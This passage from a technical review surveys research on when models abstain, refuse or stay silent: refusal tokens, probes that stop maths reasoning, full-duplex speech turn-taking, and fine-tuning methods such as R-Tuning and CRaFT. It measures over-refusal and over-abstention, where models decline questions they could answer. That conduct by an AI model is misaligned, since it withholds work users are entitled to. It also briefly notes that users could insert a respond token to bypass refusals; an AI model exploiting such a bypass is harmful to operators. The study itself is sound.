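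The first experiment used a small network that learned invented facts, each linking one input token to one output token. Without ABSTAIN, the network gave confident wrong outputs for 95% of the inputs missing from its facts. With ABSTAIN, it declined all of them. This result is less impressive than it sounds because many of the "unseen" inputs probably appeared in training with ABSTAIN as their label, since the corruption shifted an input token by a random offset, turning it into a different token. This could also explain why the network declined 45% of the facts it had seen only once, all of which the network without ABSTAIN got right.

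Kanber then fine-tuned a compressed version of BERT on the first version of SQuAD. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Share of contexts corrupted | Accuracy on normal questions | Abstention on normal questions | Abstention on nonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 2.3% | 55.5% |
| 10% | 55.0% | 3.2% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 55.2% | 8.5% | 94.5% |

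At 10% corruption, the model declined 89% of the nonsense questions, and its accuracy on normal questions fell by 2.8 points. That drop is modest, but nonsense is an easy test. A model can recognize shuffled text by its word order, without checking whether the passage contains an answer or whether it knows the fact. It can't do this with a plausible unanswerable question, like the one in SQuAD 2.0 about the name of the 1937 whaling treaty. Kanber's training data contained no such questions, so a model could decline every nonsense question and still get every plausible unanswerable one wrong.

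A model may not be uncertain about an unanswerable question that looks plausible. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) examined a geometry problem that lacked necessary information but looked like a familiar contest question. The original model tried to solve it as one, and its token probabilities showed little uncertainty through much of the text, including where it relied on its own assumptions. Training on one kind of unanswerable input also may not help much with others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly between subject areas.

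### Stopping in the middle of reasoning

Sometimes it becomes clear that a model can't answer a question only after it has started working on it. A model that solves maths problems step by step may make a mistake after a hundred tokens, then write several hundred more before giving a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) adds an abstention action that can end the response at any token. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward $r$, representing the value of a fallback such as asking a person or a stronger model.

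At each point in the text, let $V$ be the probability that the model will eventually get the right answer if it continues. Because a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, $V$ is also the expected reward for continuing without a later chance to stop. The model should abstain as soon as $V < r$, where $r$ is the reward for abstaining. For example, if $r = 0.3$, the model should continue a solution that starts with $V = 0.6$. If an algebra mistake then lowers $V$ to 0.1, abstaining earns 0.2 more on average than continuing and saves the remaining tokens.

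Davidov and colleagues proved that, if $V$ is known exactly, this rule does at least as well as either never abstaining or applying the same threshold to the question alone. It does not always beat a check at a later fixed point, because it counts the value of finishing the solution but not the value of looking a little further before deciding. Suppose $V$ is 0.25 now, but the next line will show whether the solution works, which has a 25% chance, or is hopeless. The rule stops at once and earns 0.3. A system that waited one more line and stopped only if the solution was hopeless would earn $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.475$ on average.

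In practice $V$ is unknown, so the researchers trained a probe, a small network that estimates it from the model's hidden state. They generated complete solutions and labelled every position in each solution by whether the final answer was right. The system ended the response whenever the probe's estimate fell below a threshold, and the language model itself did not learn to produce the abstention action.

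The experiments used Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math 7B on two sets of maths problems. On school-level problems, where both models were already right almost 90% of the time, declining 10% of the questions raised accuracy on the rest to 92%. The gains were larger on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table compares OlympiadBench results when the system declined 90% of the questions.

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Best method that decides from the question | Best method that decides after 100 tokens | Check at every token |
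|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

These accuracies cover only the one question in ten that the system answered. For every 100 competition problems, Phi-3-mini with the probe would give about six right answers and four wrong ones, compared with 16 right and 84 wrong without abstention. Coverage this low makes sense only if a good fallback exists.

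Checking throughout the solution uses more tokens than deciding from the question alone, because the model has to write part of the solution before the probe can assess it. When the system declined 10% of questions, it saved 63 to 86% as many tokens as a probe that read only the question, and when it declined 90%, it saved 92 to 95% as many. On average it stopped in the first half of the response. A probe trained on one set of maths problems also worked well on the other, so it had probably learned more than the style of one set.

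The same rule can stop harmful text. On prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, the researchers rewarded non-toxic responses instead of correct ones. Once the system stopped 30% of Qwen's responses, all the rest were non-toxic, while the best rival method had to stop 60% to get the same result.

### Deciding before the reply begins

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to decide whether to decline at the start of its reply. The paper uses "refusal" for both abstention and refusal as defined here. In the fine-tuning data, every reply that declines begins with a refuse token, and every other reply begins with a respond token. The model learns to predict one of the two and then write a matching reply. Unlike the IDK token, the refuse token is followed by a full sentence in which the model can give its reasons.

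After training, the operator can change how often the model refuses by setting a threshold $T$. The system emits the refuse token if the token's probability exceeds $T$, so a lower $T$ means more refusals. For example, when asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", the model with a low threshold starts with the refuse token and explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it starts with the respond token and says Orwell wrote it in 1952.

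The main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations, along with about 10,000 examples of declining and about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble questions to decline but deserve an answer. Adding the two tokens to this data improved the model even without a threshold. It declined more of the questions it should have in every category, and the share of contrast questions it wrongly declined fell from 18.2% to 13.3%.

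A developer can also use a separate token for each reason to decline. Jain and colleagues trained a model with five such tokens, then lowered the threshold for only two, which mark questions that treat the model as a person and questions with no definite answer. The table shows how often the models declined each kind of question.

| Tokens and threshold | Treats model as a person | No definite answer | Incomplete | Unsafe | Beyond the model's abilities | Contrast (should answer) |
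|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refuse token, no threshold | 87.8% | 85.8% | 90.7% | 99.5% | 90.4% | 13.3% |
| One refuse token, T = 0.1 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 95.0% | 100% | 94.8% | 22.8% |
| Five tokens, no threshold | 85.2% | 85.6% | 88.8% | 99.2% | 85.4% | 11.6% |
| Five tokens, T = 0.1 for the first two | 90.1% | 93.6% | 90.1% | 98.7% | 89.2% | 11.9% |

With one token, the lower threshold made the model decline more questions of every kind, including 22.8% of those it should have answered. With separate tokens, refusals rose mainly on questions the researchers wanted it to decline, and over-refusal barely changed. However, the researchers chose the threshold of 0.1 using the test questions, so the benefit on new questions may be smaller.

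The categories also overlap. Blocking the token for questions that treat the model as a person often led the model to decline with a different token. A request for stock tips, for example, might fit that category, but the model could also decline it because it lacks current prices or because financial advice is risky.

Contrast examples mattered as much as the tokens. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to decline questions about events after its training data ended. Without contrast examples, it also declined about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding contrast examples, in the form of an equal number of answerable questions about dated events, prevented this.

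The first token strongly influences the reply but does not determine it. After the refuse token, the model answered anyway in 29 of 1,048 cases, often by saying that it had no personal opinions and then summarising what experts think. After the respond token, it declined in 46 of 323 cases. An operator who needs to know whether the model declined therefore has to check the reply. The operator must also prevent users from inserting the respond token at the start of the reply, because this might get them an answer to a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

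## Speech models that learn when to stay silent

A text chatbot decides whether to decline once per message, but a voice assistant must also decide whether the user has finished speaking. Most assistants leave this to a voice activity detector, a separate program that detects when the user has stopped so that the language model can reply. Such systems are half-duplex, meaning they either listen or speak. *Full-duplex* models do both at once, so they must choose many times a second whether to speak or stay silent. OpenAI brought this design to ChatGPT in July 2026 with its voice model GPT-Live, as Sweezy reported in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* (2026).

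### How a model outputs silence

Moshi, from the research lab Kyutai, is an early full-duplex model, and several later models share its design. According to *Moshi* (2024), it divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds. In each frame it receives eight tokens that encode the user's audio, and it generates one text token and eight audio tokens of its own. The text token comes first and guides the audio.

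English speech contains only three or four text tokens per second, so most frames have no text to output. Moshi fills them with a padding token, PAD, both between words and while it listens. Another token, EPAD, marks the last frame of padding before a word, so the model can predict that a word is about to start before it predicts which one. While Moshi listens, its audio tokens decode to a nearly silent waveform. Forcing an EPAD makes Moshi start talking immediately.

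The next table follows an invented exchange in which a user hesitates in the middle of a question.

| Frames | Time | User's audio | Moshi's text tokens | Moshi's audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0–0.40 s | "Is it" | PAD | near silence |
| 6–13 | 0.40–1.04 s | pause | PAD | near silence |
| 14–19 | 1.04–1.52 s | "raining?" | PAD | near silence |
| 20–21 | 1.52–1.68 s | quiet | PAD | near silence |
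| 22 | 1.68–1.76 s | quiet | EPAD | near silence |
| 23–26 | 1.76–2.08 s | quiet | "Yes", PAD, PAD, EPAD | "Yes" |
| 27–28 | 2.08–2.24 s | quiet | "it", EPAD | "it" |
| 29–34 | 2.24–2.72 s | quiet | "is", then PAD | "is", then near silence |

The pause inside the question lasts 0.64 seconds, but Moshi replies only 0.24 seconds after the question ends. A 0.24-second gap is about the most common one between English speakers, according to research cited in *Constructing Dynamic Conversations with Neural Back-channel Generation and Voice-line Scheduling* (Pan, Landreth and Singh, 2026). A detector that only timed the silence would either interrupt the question or reply late. Moshi can do better in principle because its input includes the words, and "Is it" is clearly unfinished.

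Moshi learned its timing from conversations. Its developers transcribed the speech, placed each word in the frame where it began and filled the gaps with padding (PAD). Their recordings included Fisher, which has 2,000 hours of phone calls with each caller on a separate channel. For each call, they picked one caller at random to play Moshi. A final stage used over 20,000 hours of synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant. In all the data, PAD is the correct output whenever the speaker playing Moshi is silent, whether or not there was something worth saying.

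### Why silence dominates training

In conversational English, about 65% of the tokens in Moshi's text stream are padding. Only a few of the remaining tokens start a reply, and those determine when Moshi replies.

If a reply starts once in every 100 listening frames, or eight seconds, a model can ignore the user entirely and give "start" a probability of 1% in every frame. Its average loss per frame is then

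$$-0.99 \log 0.99 - 0.01 \log 0.01 \approx 0.056$$

Perfect timing would lower this loss to zero, a very small gain. By comparison, a model that gives the correct word a 10% probability has a loss of 2.3 on that word. Training therefore does little to improve the timing until the model has learned almost everything else.

The usual remedy is to give rare tokens more weight in the loss. Moshi's developers halved the weight of padding during pretraining. NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) uses larger differences in fine-tuning, with a weight of 12.5 for the token that starts a reply, 7.5 for the token that ends one, 5 for text and 1 for padding.

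These weights also change when the model speaks. Let $q$ be the true chance that a reply should start in the current frame, $p$ the probability the model gives to starting, and $w$ the weight on starts. If starting and padding are the only options, the weighted loss is lowest at

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With $w = 12.5$, a true chance $q$ of 1% becomes a predicted probability of 11%. Starting a reply becomes more probable than staying silent in the model's predictions once $q$ exceeds $1/(1+w)$, or about 7%, compared with 50% without the weight. Like the penalty $L$ for wrong answers, the weight shifts the threshold for responding, but it lowers the threshold because it penalises missed replies.

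Pan and colleagues instead added a task that gives the model something to learn in every silent frame. Their system schedules recorded lines of game dialogue to sound like a conversation. An extra output head predicts how many more frames each silence will last, up to 31. Without this head, the model tended to continue whatever was happening, which the researchers call inertia bias, and nearly all the gaps between speakers shrank to just above zero. With it, the gaps and overlaps closely matched those in real conversations.

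A model can also output padding in places where it was not directly trained to. *CounselPlex* (2026), which describes a counselling model, excludes certain stretches of text from the loss, but the model generally outputs padding there anyway because padding is the most common token in its data.

Some researchers object to using so many steps on a token that carries no information. *Chronological Thinking in Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces some of the silence tokens with short notes about the user's intent and relevant facts. The notes improved the replies without delaying them, because the model stops writing notes when the user stops speaking. *The Silent Thought* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the notes with vectors that the model feeds back into itself while it listens, and a small head predicts when to speak. In both systems,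 the model does useful computation while it is silent, as with the pause tokens in *Catch Your Breath*.

### Naming the reason for silence

A padding token doesn't show whether the model is waiting for the user to finish or has nothing to add. Yang, Fujita and Sudo (2026), in *DuplexCascade*, train a model to name the state of the conversation. Their system transcribes the user's speech and sends the latest text to a language model, Qwen2 7B, every 0.6 seconds. The model outputs a state token, followed by part of a reply if it is speaking:

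| State token | Situation | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| user is speaking | The user's turn continues, perhaps after a pause | Stays silent |
| user finish speaking | The user's turn is over | Starts replying |
| user is interrupting | The user talks over the reply | Stops |
| user backchannel | The user says "okay" during the reply | Continues |
| user is thinking | The user is quiet after the reply | Stays silent |
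| system backchannel | A short response would fit | Plays a recorded one |

Conversations with such labels are scarce, so the researchers made them from 50,000 text dialogues. They cut each user turn into pieces and labelled all but the last piece "user is speaking". After 10% of the pieces, they inserted one to five empty ones with the same label to represent pauses. They also inserted empty pieces after the system's replies and labelled those "user is thinking". The model can tell the two kinds of silence apart by what came before them, although it reads only text and can't use tone of voice.

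On Full-Duplex-Bench, a test of turn-taking, DuplexCascade wrongly took over during 5.8% of synthetic pauses and 22.2% of pauses from real conversations. The figures for PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model with the same padding tokens as Moshi, were 35.8% and 43.1%. But DuplexCascade replied to only 83.2% of finished turns, compared with 90.8% for PersonaPlex, and took 1.7 seconds to reply rather than 0.2. It probably stays silent during some pauses because it is slow to respond.

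The results above are for a version without the "system backchannel" token. When Yang and colleagues added it, the average delay fell to 0.6 seconds, but takeovers during synthetic pauses rose to 34.3%. Teaching the model to make brief remarks while listening apparently made it more likely to speak in general.

### A head for brief responses

In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-Duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two tendencies. A *backchannel* is a short response, such as "uh-huh", that a listener makes while the other person is talking. They gave PersonaPlex a small head that reads the hidden state in each frame and estimates the probability that a backchannel should start in the next one. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the system forces a backchannel token into the text stream, and the model then chooses the words. Training never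 rewards the model for producing this token, so only the head decides when to use it.

Backchannels start in only about 1% of frames. To keep the other 99% from dominating the loss, training multiplies each frame's loss by $(1-\tilde p)^2$, where $\tilde p$ is the probability the head gives to the correct label. A frame with $\tilde p = 0.95$ counts for 0.0025 of its normal weight. Training uses only frames in which the user is speaking and the model is silent.

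The table shows how the threshold affected PersonaPlex. The middle setting aims for the rate at which people backchannel.

| Version | Backchannels relative to original | Takeovers at synthetic pauses | Takeovers at real pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 48% | 44% |
| High threshold | 1.8 | 57% | 62% |
| Human rate | 1.9 | 58% | 63% |
| Low threshold | 5.6 | 77% | 77% |

The threshold controls the number of backchannels, but the model also takes over more often when the user pauses. Takeovers rose even at the highest threshold, so the additional training may be partly responsible. In a smaller model called F-Actor, however, takeovers fell from 41% to 34% of synthetic pauses at the human backchannel rate.

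In a listening test, people rated the placement of backchannels in short clips of human conversation. The head's placement scored 4.37 out of 5, the original placement 4.34 and random placement 3.77. The head's timing therefore seems good, although raters also gave random timing a fairly high score.

Turn-taking scores are hard to compare across papers. Züfle and colleagues report that Moshi took over during 44.5% of synthetic pauses, while *DuplexCascade* reports 98.5% for Moshi.

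### When models take the floor

Sometimes a listener should speak before a turn has ended, for example to warn a speaker who is about to do something dangerous. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged et al., 2026) tests whether full-duplex models do this.

The researchers wrote 40 monologues on everyday topics and made ten versions of each that differed in only one sentence. Synthetic voices read them aloud, with the gaps between words cut to at most 0.12 seconds to give the models few pauses to speak in. Except in the silence condition, the speaker continued immediately after the key sentence. They counted a response if the model started to say at least four words within four seconds. Each percentage below comes from at least 200 trials.

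| What the speaker does | Moshi | PersonaPlex | VoiceChat | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Raon-SpeechChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a neutral remark | 7% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Asks the model a question | 15% | 34% | 0% | 1% | 35% |
| Makes the same request as a statement | 17% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Asks a rhetorical question | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Can't recall a word | 8% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
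| States a false fact | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Repeats a sentence | 10% | 14% | 0% | 1% | 38% |
| Describes an imminent dangerous action | 10% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Says "that's all from me" but continues | 7% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Stops for 1.5 seconds | 12% | 83% | 20% | 98% | 68% |

VoiceChat and MiniCPM-o almost never spoke unless the speaker stopped, while Raon-SpeechChat often spoke regardless of what the speaker said. The results for Moshi and PersonaPlex are more informative because these models responded to some cues and not others. Direct questions raised their response rates by 8 and 24 percentage points respectively, hazards raised them by 3 and 6 points, and false facts changed them by no more than 3 points.

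A model might become more likely to speak without actually speaking. To check, Peng and colleagues measured the probability that Moshi and PersonaPlex gave to all text tokens except PAD and EPAD. Over the two seconds after a question, this probability was 0.13 higher than after a neutral remark in Moshi and 0.07 higher in PersonaPlex. After a silence, it was 0.06 higher in Moshi and 0.30 higher in PersonaPlex. After a false fact, it was 0.03 lower in Moshi and 0.02 lower in PersonaPlex. The researchers did not report it for hazards.

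Lack of opportunity does not explain the results. When the speaker stopped for 1.5 seconds after the key sentence, PersonaPlex responded to 83% of neutral remarks, 79% of false facts and 82% of hazards. Moshi responded more often to false facts and hazards (21% each) than to neutral remarks (12%), but this difference disappeared when the recordings had natural pauses instead. Asking the models at the start to interrupt if the speaker said something wrong or unsafe had almost no effect.

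The replies were also poor. In another experiment, the speaker stopped for ten seconds after the key sentence. PersonaPlex spoke in every hazard trial, but only 7% of its replies contained a warning, and only 4% of Moshi's did. The models challenged false facts in 14 to 15% of their replies, while 74 to 82% of their replies to direct questions were relevant. Another language model judged the replies.

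These results fit the way the models learned silence. In training, PAD meant that a particular speaker was not talking, which depends mostly on whose turn it is rather than on whether the speaker has something important to say. People rarely interrupt each other to correct facts, so phone calls contain few examples of such interruptions. Moshi's synthetic data did include corrections, such as answering "no" to "Is the Eiffel Tower in Beijing?", but these only teach the model to correct a user who has asked a question.

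The labels in DuplexCascade have the same gap. The correct output after every unfinished part of a user's turn is "User is speaking", even if the user is about to mix bleach with ammonia, so training would penalize an early warning.

Training on silence can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed to give warnings when they did speak. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the models fail to detect the problem or detect it and stay silent. Moshi and PersonaPlex are also weak at answering questions. They score about 30 out of 100 on VoiceBench, a test of spoken question answering and instruction following, while DuplexCascade scores 65. A more capable model might therefore at least give better warnings once it starts speaking.

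### Silence as a malfunction

A full-duplex model can also fall silent because it has stopped working properly. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) played 40 recorded conversations to five models for up to an hour each. They defined prolonged silence as fewer than three words a minute for two minutes in a row.

Moshi fell silent for prolonged periods in all of its runs, and PersonaPlex did in 85%. They also repeated phrases, such as "you go back to your normal life", in 65% and 90% of their runs respectively, and both eventually produced gibberish in every run. The other three models keep the whole conversation in memory and ran out of space within 5 to 18 minutes. One of them, BayLing-Duplex, fell silent in every run before running out of space.

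Moshi and PersonaPlex keep only the last 3,000 frames, or four minutes, in a memory cache. The training code that the researchers examined for Moshi starts every example with an empty cache, so during training the model always has access to the first entry. In a long conversation, the system eventually discards that entry. When the researchers varied the length of the cache, silence began after about 1.6 times that length and gibberish after about 2.7 times. Exempting only the first entry from being discarded prevented gibberish in every run.

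Repetition has a different cause. When Kim and colleagues inserted the word "purple" into the models' recent output, the models said it more often over the next 20 seconds, and more insertions had a stronger effect. A standard remedy is to lower the scores of recently used words, but in a full-duplex model this makes silence more likely, because words and padding share a softmax. If words have a total probability of 40% and the penalty halves the ratio of words to padding, their probability falls to 25%. The researchers therefore raised all word scores equally after the penalty to restore the words' original total probability. They also gradually lowered the score of PAD when both the model and the user had been quiet for a long time.

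Without any retraining, these changes together reduced prolonged silence from 100% to 7.5% of Moshi's runs and from 85% to 47.5% of PersonaPlex's. In most of the affected PersonaPlex runs, the model resumed speaking within another minute. Repetition fell to 0% and 2.5%, respectively, and gibberish disappeared. The changes also worked in live conversations with another language model, where each problem occurred in at most 10% of sessions.

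### Video assistants

Assistants that watch live video face the same choice. A user might ask one to say when a train arrives, and it must then stay silent until that happens. According to *IPIBench* (2026), an early model called VideoLLM-online stayed silent by predicting an end-of-sequence token. Newer systems such as *BLIP-Live* (2026) also decide at every time step whether to speak, and *InteractionBench* (2026) tests models by asking them every second whether to speak.

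Silence dominates the training data here too. In *Beyond Answering* (2026), the average clip has 24 silent steps in the first two stages of training and 42 in the third. Its method gives less weight to decisions the model already gets right, as the backchannel head does. *AURA* (2026) divides the weight of each silent message by the number of silent messages in the example, so 40 of them together count as much as one. *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild* (2026) gives full weight to the first silence token in a run, less to the repeats and more to the start of a response.

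Models may need relatively little data to learn when to speak. In *EvoStreaming* (2026), an existing video model generated 1,000 examples of when to speak and when to stay silent, then learned from them. *EvoStreaming* used no outside annotators and did not change the model's architecture.

Video tests can tie silence more closely to what the model knows. *InteractionBench* defines the earliest moment at which the video contains enough evidence for an answer, so silence before then is correct because the evidence is incomplete, regardless of turn-taking. *AURA* applies a similar principle in training by excluding all but the last response in each example from the loss, because learning from the earlier ones would encourage the model to answer on incomplete evidence. In these systems, silence can also be a temporary abstention that ends when the missing evidence appears.

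## Fine-tuning on the model's own mistakes

Unlike a video assistant, a chatbot that lacks a fact can't wait for it to appear. Developers commonly teach a chatbot which questions to decline by quizzing it, grading its answers and fine-tuning it on the results.

### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The model answers each question in a training set once. Each training example then contains the question, the correct answer, a prompt asking whether the model is sure, and a reply, which is "I am sure" if the model answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it didn't.

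The next table shows this for three of the researchers' test questions, treating an ordinarily fine-tuned model's answers as the first attempts. The last column shows R-Tuning-R, a variant that replaces the answer to a missed question with one of 16 stock phrases.

| Question | First attempt | Correct answer | R-Tuning target | R-Tuning-R target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Lion Air headquartered? | Jakarta | Jakarta | "Jakarta", then "I am sure" | "Jakarta" |
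| What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in? | Music | Physics | "Physics", then "I am unsure" | "The answer is unknown" |
| Where did Hippolyte Le Bas die? | Lyon | Paris | "Paris", then "I am unsure" | "It is not known" |

In the main version, the training examples put "I am unsure" only after correct answers, but in use the phrase follows whatever the model has written. The model is therefore never trained on wrong answers marked as doubtful, and has to learn instead which questions and answers are unfamiliar to it.

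After training, the model answers a question and then completes the sentence about whether it is sure. The probability of "sure", combined with the probability of the answer, gives a confidence score. The researchers measured average precision, which is 100% if every correct answer gets a higher score than every wrong one. They compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions:

| Test | 7B, ordinary | 7B, R-Tuning | 13B, ordinary | 13B, R-Tuning |
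|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (simple facts), topics in training | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 78.1% | 74.6% | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (academic questions), subjects in training | 58.2% | 59.1% | 51.9% | 68.9% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 66.4% | 68.7% | 67.4% | 77.4% |
| HaluEval, after training on five other datasets | 76.2% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 80.4% |

The 13B model improved on every test in the table, including those outside its training topics, while the 7B model's results were mixed. After training on the five datasets together, the 7B model also scored lower than its ordinary counterpart on MMLU, 54.2% against 63.9%. Average precision rises when a model gets more answers right or ranks them better, so it does not isolate the effect on confidence.

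The R-Tuning-R results show more clearly how many right answers a model loses by declining. On new ParaRel topics, the 13B version answered 30% of the questions and got 76% of those right. That is 23 right answers and 7 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 42 and 58 after ordinary fine-tuning. On the training topics, it gave 38 right answers and 6 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 67 and 33, so it lost about as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones.

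On the training topics, R-Tuning-R mostly answered questions that the model could already get right before fine-tuning. The original model was right on 79% of the questions that R-Tuning-R answered, compared with 42% of all questions.

The 13B R-Tuning model also declined 96 to 98% of questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented animal called a Leogoteo lives. Ordinary fine-tuning led to refusals on 2 to 12% of them. But these tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

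Zhang and colleagues conclude that declining is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. That conflicts with the earlier evidence of poor transfer between subject areas, and Wen and colleagues note that other researchers also found poor transfer between models. R-Tuning's own results are consistent with both views, since one model gained 13 points on new ParaRel topics and another lost 3.

### Replacing the answer with "I don't know"

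Later work often calls the replacement version R-Tuning. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, describes the method as assigning "I don't know" to questions the model can't answer. Two other projects developed this version in more detail, and both sampled ten answers per question instead of one.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with a method they call Idk-SFT. They counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly in all ten attempts. They then trained the model to answer known questions with one of its own correct answers, and all other questions with a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond its knowledge.

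In their simplest version, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) used a far lower threshold in *Alignment for Honesty*, counting a question as known if even one answer in ten was correct. A question that a model gets right half the time would be "unknown" in Idk-SFT but "known" here, so the label depends on the developer's tolerance for error as well as on the model.

About 45% of the TriviaQA test questions met Idk-SFT's strict standard for a known question. When told that it could say "I don't know", the original model answered 37.4% of all questions correctly and declined another 29.6% that counted as unknown. After Idk-SFT, it answered 28.6% correctly and declined 46.2% that counted as unknown. Cheng and colleagues add these two percentages to get a "truthful" rate, which rose from 66.9% to 74.8%. This measure favours caution, because declining a question counts as a success even if the model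 gets it right nine times out of ten.

*Direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other, recovered most of the lost answers. For questions the model knew, the correct answer was preferred to "I don't know", and for questions it didn't know, "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer. Correct answers rose to 39.3% and the truthful rate to 77.9%. Unlike fine-tuning on fixed targets, training on these pairs shows the model that declining a known question is a mistake.

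Yang and colleagues tried to keep more of the information in the ten samples. One version puts a statement of confidence, such as "I'm about 90% confident", before each known answer. Another, called Multisample, turns every sample into a training example, much as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK), and replaces each wrong answer with "I'm not able to answer". The table gives results for Llama 2 13B Chat on TriviaQA. "Unknown" questions are those that neither the original model nor the tuned model answered correctly.

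| Method | Unknown questions declined | Previously correct questions declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Instruction only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| One in ten counts as known | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Training a model to state its confidence in words looks like the best choice unless errors would do serious harm. The trained model declined almost as many unknown questions as one trained with Multisample and kept nearly all of its original accuracy, though the accuracy figure also counts correct answers given with a disclaimer.

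### Why the labels go stale

Yang and colleagues define "known" relative to a particular version of the model, so each new version needs a new quiz. People's judgments about which requests are harmful, by contrast, don't change when a developer releases a new model.

Cheng and colleagues tested what happens when the labels come from somewhere else. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on labels made by quizzing two other models of the same size:

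| Model that supplied the labels | Correct answers | Rightly declined | Wrongly declined | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan2 7B Chat | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

With Baichuan2's labels, the model lost over two-thirds of its correct answers. The mismatch in knowledge is probably only part of the cause, because the borrowed datasets also contained more "I don't know" labels, which would make a model more cautious even if its knowledge matched them.

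Labels can also become outdated during the training run that uses them. In R-Tuning's experiments, the 13B model answered 42% of questions on the training topics correctly before fine-tuning and 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. R-Tuning-R answered only 44% of them. It seems to have learned to decline at a rate that suited the original model, although many of those questions had become answerable.

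### Over-abstention and CRaFT

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trace over-abstention to two conflicts in the training data. One is the *static conflict*, in which similar questions get opposite labels. Suppose a model guesses the birthplaces of two equally obscure painters and gets one right by chance. The target for that question is the town, and the target for the other is "I don't know". The model's hidden states for the two questions are nearly identical, so it can't satisfy both targets by recognising what it knows. If most such questions are labelled "I don't know", it will tend to decline them all.

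A *dynamic conflict* arises when the model learns to answer a question during fine-tuning while its training target for that question is still "I don't know". To measure this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then tested it on the others. On MMLU, the probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5, though it did not always cross 0.5. On TriviaQA, only 12% to 23% of the low-scoring questions improved, depending on the length of the fine-tuning.

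Their method, CRaFT, filters the training data in two steps:

1. It labels a question for answering if the original model's correctness is above a threshold. It labels a question "I don't know" only if correctness is below the threshold and fell during the rehearsal. It discards low-scoring questions that improved or stayed the same.
2. Among the questions to answer, it keeps those on which the model was most certain. Among the "I don't know" questions, it keeps those on which the model was least certain. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers.

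The second step separates the groups, but it also tends to drop a question from CRaFT's training data when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, because the model is then highly certain.

To score the results, Zhu and colleagues compare each tuned model with the original. If $P_c$ and $P_w$ are the shares of all questions that the tuned model gets right and wrong, and $P_c^0$ and $P_w^0$ are the original model's shares, the score works out to

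$$\text{THS} = P_c - \frac{P_c^0}{P_w^0}\,P_w$$

This is the usual score with a penalty of $L = P_c^0/P_w^0$ for each wrong answer, so the original model scores zero. The penalty is about 2 on MMLU and TriviaQA, 4 on ARC (school science) and 0.7 on Natural Questions (real search queries). The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, with right and wrong answers as shares of all questions. The middle column shows results when the labels depend on correctness alone.

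| Test | Original: right / wrong | Correctness only: right / wrong (THS) | CRaFT: right / wrong (THS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 (20.4) | 53.3 / 9.6 (34.0) |
| ARC, after MMLU training | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 (12.2) | 74.1 / 12.7 (21.4) |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 (18.8) | 43.5 / 10.9 (21.5) |
| Natural Questions, after TriviaQA training | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 (−0.1) | 19.0 / 27.5 (0.4) |

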